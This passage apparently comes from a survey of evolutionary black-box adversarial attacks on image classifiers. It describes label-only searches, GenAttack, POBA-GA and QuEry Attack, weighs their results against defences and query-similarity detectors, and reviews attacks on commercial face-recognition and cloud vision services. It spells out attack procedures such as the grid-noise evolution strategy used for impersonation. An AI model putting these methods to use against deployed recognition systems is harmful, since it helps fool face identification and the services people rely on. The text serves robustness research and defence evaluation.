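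When a model returns only a label, all candidates that fail to change it have the same fitness, so selection cannot favor one over another. A successful candidate seldom turns up by chance, because small random noise usually leaves a deep network's label unchanged.

A label-only search can avoid this by starting from a picture that already has the wrong label and moving toward the original. SparseEvo, described earlier, does this with masks. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolution strategy on pixel values. In both, the fitness is the L2 distance to the original for pictures that meet the attacker's goal and infinity for all others. An implementation can compute the distance first and reject a candidate that is farther away without querying the model.

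In face recognition, an untargeted attack is called a dodging attack and aims to stop the system from recognising the person. Its search can start from random noise. A targeted attack is called an impersonation attack and aims to make the system take the person for someone else. Its search starts from a photograph of that other person, so, as with SparseEvo, an early success means little because the picture still shows the other person.

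The search keeps one picture at a time and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw random noise on a grid of 45 by 45 points with three colour values each, or 6,075 numbers, and set all but a random selection of them to zero.
2. Enlarge the noise to the size of the picture and add it to the current picture.
3. Move the result a small part of the way toward the original.
4. Keep the new picture if it still meets the goal and is closer to the original than before.
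5. After each success, adjust how widely the noise varies at each grid point, so that later steps favour the points that have moved most in recent successes.

The last step is a simplified CMA-ES that keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The third step, which moves the picture toward the original, matters because random changes alone rarely do so. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random change is almost always nearly perpendicular to the direction of the original, so it increases the distance. If a picture has 6,075 entries and each random change is a tenth as long as the remaining distance, only about one change in 20,000 brings the picture closer. If the search also moves the picture 1% of the way toward the original each time, nearly every change brings it closer, and the search only has to check whether the label is still wrong.

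Dong and colleagues prove more generally that, with unbiased noise of a fixed strength, the chance of an improvement falls at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the number of entries. Weaker noise would succeed more often, but each success would gain very little. A strong pull toward the original often restores the correct label, so the algorithm adjusts the strength of the pull during the run.

### Why the budget matters so much

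A label-only attack that starts from a success cannot fail in the ordinary sense. Its result is the size of the change that remains when the queries run out. Dong and colleagues measured this for three earlier label-only attacks. The table gives the sizes they report for dodging attacks on SphereFace, a face recognition network:

| Queries | Boundary Attack | Optimisation-based attack | NES adapted to labels |
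|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3e-2 | 1.2e-2 | 1.4e-1 |
| 5,000 | 9.3e-3 | 2.9e-3 | 3.8e-2 |
| 10,000 | 7.0e-4 | 1.3e-3 | 2.4e-2 |
| 100,000 | 1.9e-5 | 7.1e-5 | 7.4e-3 |

The Boundary Attack, which walks at random along the edge of the wrong class, makes larger changes than the optimisation-based attack at 1,000 and 5,000 queries but smaller ones at 10,000 and 100,000. The same reversal occurs on the two other networks in the study. A claim that one label-only attack makes smaller changes than another is therefore incomplete without the number of queries, and a tester should report the size of the changes at several query budgets.

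Dong and colleagues report that their evolution strategy finds smaller perturbations with fewer queries than these attacks. Their design combines several features (the grid, the selection of points, the pull and the adapted noise), each of which could be used without the others.

### Estimating scores from labels

POBA-GA, the genetic algorithm that shrinks its perturbation after the first success, instead uses random noise to score candidates on a label-only model. Chen and colleagues make 100 noisy copies of each candidate, query the model on each copy, and use the share of copies that receive each label as a substitute for the class probabilities. The model might label 70 copies of a picture near the boundary "cat" and 30 "dog", but label 95 copies of a picture farther away "cat". The search can then rank the two pictures, although the model would label both "cat".

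With 100 noisy copies, an estimated share near one half has a standard error of five percentage points, so the search often ranks similar candidates wrongly. Far from the decision boundary, the estimate may give no information. If noise changes the label only 1% of the time, all 100 copies keep the original label in 37% of attempts, and the fitness is flat again.

In a test on VGG19, the success rate fell from 98% when the model returned probabilities to 73% when it returned only labels. The average number of queries before the first success rose about 12-fold, from 536 to 6,276. However, Chen and colleagues write in the text that it rose about 100-fold, the increase expected if every score takes 100 queries and the search needs as many candidates as before.

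The lower figure, 6,276 queries, is hard to explain. At 100 queries per candidate, it covers only about 63 candidates, barely more than one generation of the 50 children that POBA-GA produces on ImageNet pictures. With full probabilities, the attack needed about ten generations. Perhaps the label-only attack succeeded only on pictures where the starting noise almost fooled the classifier, or the population was smaller, or the count leaves out some of the copies. A tester should plan for a hundredfold increase in queries.

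### Gradient masking

Some defences use gradient masking, which makes the gradient zero, random or misleading. A white-box attack then moves in a useless direction, but the pictures that fool the model still exist. Alzantot and colleagues cite an analysis of nine defences from a 2018 conference, all said to resist white-box attacks, which found that seven relied on gradient masking.

Bit-depth reduction, a simple example, rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient with respect to the original picture is zero almost everywhere. A larger change can push the value over a rounding threshold, which changes the network's input by a whole level. Three bits per colour value give eight levels, about 36 steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255. If pixel values are spread evenly,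 an attack limited to six steps can push about a third of them over a threshold. Rounding turns each of those changes into one of 36 steps, so the defence may amplify the attack even though it blocks the gradient.

Masking the gradient does not stop an evolutionary algorithm, because the algorithm compares scores at points some distance apart and does not need the gradient. The same is true of random sampling, Square Attack and other methods that take large enough steps. Defeating a masked model therefore shows that the defence was weak, but does not show how good the search was.

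Lapid and colleagues tested their genetic algorithm, QuEry Attack, on Inception-v3 with three defences in front of it: JPEG compression, rounding to three bits, and smoothing, which averages each pixel with its neighbours. They present the results as evidence for their algorithm. The table gives success rates and median queries with an L∞ limit of 6/255, and their results for the undefended network.

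| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0%, 428 queries | 99.5%, 276 queries |
| JPEG compression | 93.5%, 287 queries | 99.5%, 311 queries |
| Three-bit rounding | 96.0%, 72 queries | 99.5%, 145 queries |
| Smoothing | 99.0%, 6 queries | 99.5%, 144 queries |

In five of the six defended cases, the attack needed fewer queries than without a defence, and its success rate was never lower. These transformations seem to have made the network easier to fool, perhaps because they remove detail that it relied on. With limits of 12/255 and 18/255, every median was 27 queries or fewer, so the random stripes of the first generation fooled the defended network on at least half the pictures, before any evolution.

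### GenAttack against defences

Alzantot and colleagues gave GenAttack a harder task, since its attacks are targeted. They first tested it on an Inception-v3 network with ensemble adversarial training. This training adds adversarial images made on other, already trained models to the training data, so it mainly protects against perturbations that an attacker creates on another model and transfers. It had been the most effective defence against such transfers in a 2017 competition.

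They used the same 100 pictures, target labels and limit of 0.05 as in their test of the undefended network:

| Attack | Undefended network | Ensemble adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 100%, 11,081 queries | 95%, 21,966 queries |
| GenAttack without the smaller grid and shrinking mutations | 100%, 97,493 queries | 93%, 163,995 queries |
| ZOO | 18%, 2,611,456 queries | 6%, 3,584,623 queries |
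| Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack | 100% | 100% |

The defence doubled GenAttack's median query count and stopped the attack on five pictures in 100. The white-box attack still succeeded on every picture, so each one still had an adversarial version within the limit after the training. GenAttack's result shows that a model can resist transferred perturbations and still be fooled by an attack that queries it directly. The result is only weak evidence about models that withstand strong white-box attacks.

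The other tests put a transformation in front of the network. Total variance minimisation, the slowest of the three, randomly drops half the pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest by solving a denoising problem, so the same image gets different scores on different queries.

| Defence | L∞ limit | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93%, 2,796 queries | 95%, 16,301 queries |
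| JPEG compression | 0.15 | 88%, 3,541 queries | 89%, 23,822 queries |
| Total variance minimisation | 0.15 | 70%, 5,888 × 32 queries | – |

The limit for the last two defences is three times as large as for the first and for the undefended CIFAR-10 network. The fall from 93% to 88% therefore understates how much more JPEG compression hindered the attack than bit-depth reduction did. Without results for the last two defences at 0.05, it is unclear how much of the 88% and the 70% is due to the looser limit.

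ZOO succeeded on 8% of ImageNet images when the classifier was defended by bit-depth reduction and on none when it was defended by JPEG compression. Alzantot and colleagues conclude that many attacks that estimate gradients cannot be applied directly to such defences, which is probably too broad. ZOO changes one entry at a time by a small amount, which rounding can erase. An attack that adds noise to every entry at once, as the natural evolution strategy (NES) does, will push some entries over a rounding threshold and change the score.

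Random defences pose a different problem, since a candidate may score well by luck. GenAttack queried each candidate 32 times and averaged the fitness, which cuts the random error by a factor of 5.7. It needed a median of 188,416 queries, more than the 100,000 that Alzantot and colleagues allowed in their main CIFAR-10 tests. Such a defence increases the number of queries an attack needs but does not make the attack impossible.

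It also makes success harder to define. Alzantot and colleagues counted a picture as successful if it received the target label three times in a row. A picture that gets the target label 80% of the time passes that test about half the time, and one that gets it 50% of the time passes one time in eight. If the search repeats the test in every generation, even the weaker picture will probably pass soon. A tester can avoid this by querying the finished picture, say, 100 more times and reporting the share of target labels.

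Without retraining, total variance minimisation also cut the network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 80% to 40%. An untargeted attack would therefore appear to succeed on many pictures that the defence had already caused the network to misclassify. The targeted attack is a fairer test, because errors caused by the defence alone would seldom produce the chosen label.

### Adversarially trained models

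Standard adversarial training generates new adversarial pictures against the network throughout training and teaches it to label them correctly. It aims to keep the label the same for any change to a picture within a chosen limit, which would leave fewer adversarial pictures for any search to find, with or without gradients.

Lapid and colleagues tested QuEry Attack on two such networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The last column gives the range across the three ordinary networks from their main experiment:

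| Network | L∞ limit | Success and median queries | Ordinary networks, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2, ImageNet | 6/255 | 93.5%, 1,187 | 99.5–100%, 77–276 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, ImageNet | 12/255 | 98.0%, 98 | 100%, 1–22 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 12/255 | 85.0%, 487 | 97.5–100%, 20–96 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 18/255 | 94.5%, 156 | 99–100%, 2–8 |

They conclude that their attack breaks these strongly defended models. But RobustBench ranks models at limits of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and every limit in the table is at least one and a half times as large. Adversarial training targets only perturbations within a set limit, so these tests do not show that either model fails at what it was trained to do. The tests do show that the training still helped beyond that limit, because in every row, fooling the robust network took at least four times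 as many queries as fooling the most resistant ordinary one.

The success rates may also be somewhat too high. Lapid and colleagues reused 200 pictures from their earlier experiments, chosen because ordinary networks classified them correctly. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures, so the robust networks may have mislabelled some of them before any attack. The paper describes a check for this in the tests with JPEG compression, rounding and smoothing, but not in the tests on robust networks.

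### Training on POBA-GA's own pictures

Chen and colleagues used their attack, POBA-GA, to build a defence. They retrained each network on 20 classes, with 900 normal and 100 adversarial pictures per class. In one version, POBA-GA made all the adversarial pictures. In the other, five white-box attacks each made 20 per class. The table gives the range of attack success rates across three ImageNet networks.

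| Attack | Before retraining | After training on white-box pictures | After training on POBA-GA pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| POBA-GA | 95–98% | 85–88% | 32–34% |
| AutoZOOM, black-box | 100% | 76–79% | 73–76% |
| ZOO, black-box | 88–90% | 78–80% | 72–74% |
| Boundary Attack, label-only | 70–72% | 50–52% | 51–54% |
| Basic iterative method, white-box | 94–97% | 18–20% | 40–44% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, white-box | 99–100% | 20–22% | 50–52% |

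Training on images generated by POBA-GA protected the networks well against POBA-GA but much less against the other black-box attacks. Chen and colleagues write that it defends better against black-box attacks than training on images from white-box attacks does. On ImageNet, that advantage is at most six points against ZOO and AutoZOOM, and it disappears against the Boundary Attack. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, it is 14 to 20 points against ZOO and AutoZOOM.

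The success rates in the white-box rows are suspiciously low. A white-box attack has all the information that a black-box attack has and more, so it should succeed at least as often on the same model. Here the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack falls to about 20%, while that of AutoZOOM, which only estimates the gradient, stays near 80%. The retraining may have masked the gradients. Or the experiment may have reused white-box pictures made against the old network instead of attacking the new one, in which case the low rates measure only how well the old pictures transfer.

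The same doubt applies to the most striking figure in the table, the 32–34%. If it comes from old POBA-GA pictures, it shows that the network learned to recognise those pictures. Testing the defence would require running POBA-GA again from the beginning on the retrained network. That test would still not cover attacks that search differently, and the results for AutoZOOM and ZOO suggest that a defence trained on a fixed set of pictures from one attack would do badly against them.

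### What is known about current robust models

Recent tests give stronger evidence than the QuEry Attack tests that robust networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani and Ghamizi (2024) ran 13 popular black-box attacks against eight defences on ImageNet. They found that the most advanced attacks had limited success even against simple adversarially trained models. Models built to withstand strong white-box attacks such as AutoAttack also resisted black-box attacks better. They point out that earlier black-box papers had mostly tested attacks against weak defences.

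AutoAttack, the standard test behind the RobustBench ranking, combines three white-box attacks with Square Attack. Since Square Attack is a (1+1) evolution strategy, a model that scores well on AutoAttack has already withstood a simple evolutionary search within the stated perturbation limit. A tester who runs a new evolutionary attack on such a model should use the limit it was trained for and report which images the model misclassifies under the new attack but not under AutoAttack, because only those images show that the extra search added anything to the test.

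There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of an evolutionary attack on a robust vision transformer at the perturbation limit used in the model's training. The ViT-B/16 results in earlier sections are for ordinary models, not robust ones. Applying GenAttack's 95% or QuEry Attack's 93.5% to a current robust model would be a guess, and Djilani and Ghamizi's findings suggest it would be too high.

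### Detecting runs of similar queries

The defences so far work on one picture at a time, but the owner of a service can also examine the sequence of queries. An evolutionary attack sends hundreds or thousands of closely similar versions of one picture. With an L∞ limit of 0.05, no two candidates differ by more than 0.1 in any entry. In a one-pixel attack, two candidates differ in at most two pixels. A detector can record recent queries, measure how close each new one is to them, and block or flag a user who sends too many near-copies.

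*Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks that adapt to countermeasures, lists earlier work on stateful detection, which keeps a memory of past queries, and on analysing where a query came from. It also lists 2025 work on analysing how an attacker updates one query to make the next, and work on adding a little noise to every input so that small differences in score become unreliable.

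The argument for detecting evolutionary attacks by the similarity of their queries is that mutation, crossover and elitism all produce candidates close to existing ones. A search whose candidates did not resemble their parents would lose most of what makes it evolutionary. Attacks with high query counts also give a detector more queries to compare. GenAttack's thousands of queries per ImageNet picture would stand out in almost any log.

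However, the detector leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before. It offers no protection when the first query works, as it often did for QuEry Attack with an L∞ limit of 24/255, or when an attacker uses a universal or transferred perturbation that needs no search. Honest users also send similar pictures, such as video frames or several shots of one scene, so a strict threshold will block some honest users. Keeping a separate query record for each account misses attacks spread over many accounts, but a shared record is larger and produces more accidental matches.

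It is still unclear how these arguments balance for evolutionary attacks. The papers on GenAttack, POBA-GA, BMI-FGSM and QuEry Attack report no test against such a detector. A useful test would measure, on the same traffic, the share of attacks that succeed before the first alarm and the share of ordinary users that the detector flags. For someone testing their own model, the practical step is to measure the classifier with the detector off and the whole system with it on, and to report the two results separately.

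### Tests on commercial services

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tried evolutionary attacks on services they could reach only through paid or limited queries. The results may no longer apply, since the companies have had years to replace the models.

The earliest of these attacks, from *When George Clooney is not George Clooney* (Kim and Woo, 2018), used a genetic algorithm called GenAttack, which is different from the method of the same name by Alzantot and colleagues. It made Amazon's celebrity recognition service name the wrong person in 86.6% of cases and Naver's in 100%. These rates cover only the pictures that each service had recognised before the attack. Amazon had recognised 112 of the 119 pictures, and the attack succeeded on 97 of them. Naver had recognised fewer than half of the 119. A picture that the service merely failed to recognise after the attack counted as a failed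 attack. The method raised the noise level when it kept failing, so these percentages cannot be compared with success rates at a fixed noise limit.

Lin and colleagues tested BMI-FGSM, which evolves the signs of the gradient, on the image recognition service of Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud business. The attack was score-based but had incomplete scores, because the service returned them for at most five labels. The scores did not add up to one, and the researchers could not tell how many classes existed. They used the score of the label that the service had first given as the fitness. With an L∞ limit of 0.1 and 5,000 queries per picture, which cost about $1.50 after a free trial, the attack succeeded on 92% of pictures.

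That is 23 of 25 pictures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 99%. The success criterion was also lenient, since any change in the top label ended the search. In one published example, the service mislabelled a sign as a restaurant. But a service with a very large number of labels will have many that overlap, and a change from one acceptable label to another would also count as a success. Anyone repeating the test should have a person check each new label against the picture.

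Chen and colleagues demonstrated POBA-GA outside the laboratory. They attacked Google's cloud service with 1,000 queries and showed the result for one picture, where the confidence in the label "eggs" rose from 64% to 83% during the run. For face recognition, they paired several pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of more than 10,000 photographs, with the faces that the network mistook them for, but gave no success rate. Dong and colleagues likewise reported a successful label-only attack on a real face recognition system. These cases prove that an attack is possible, but how often it works can't be determined without the number of failures.

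A test on a service may also be harder to repeat than one on a downloaded model, because the provider may resize or compress the picture before classifying it, and may change the model without notice. If the clean pictures get different labels or scores at the end of a test than at the beginning, the attack and its controls may have been run on two different models.
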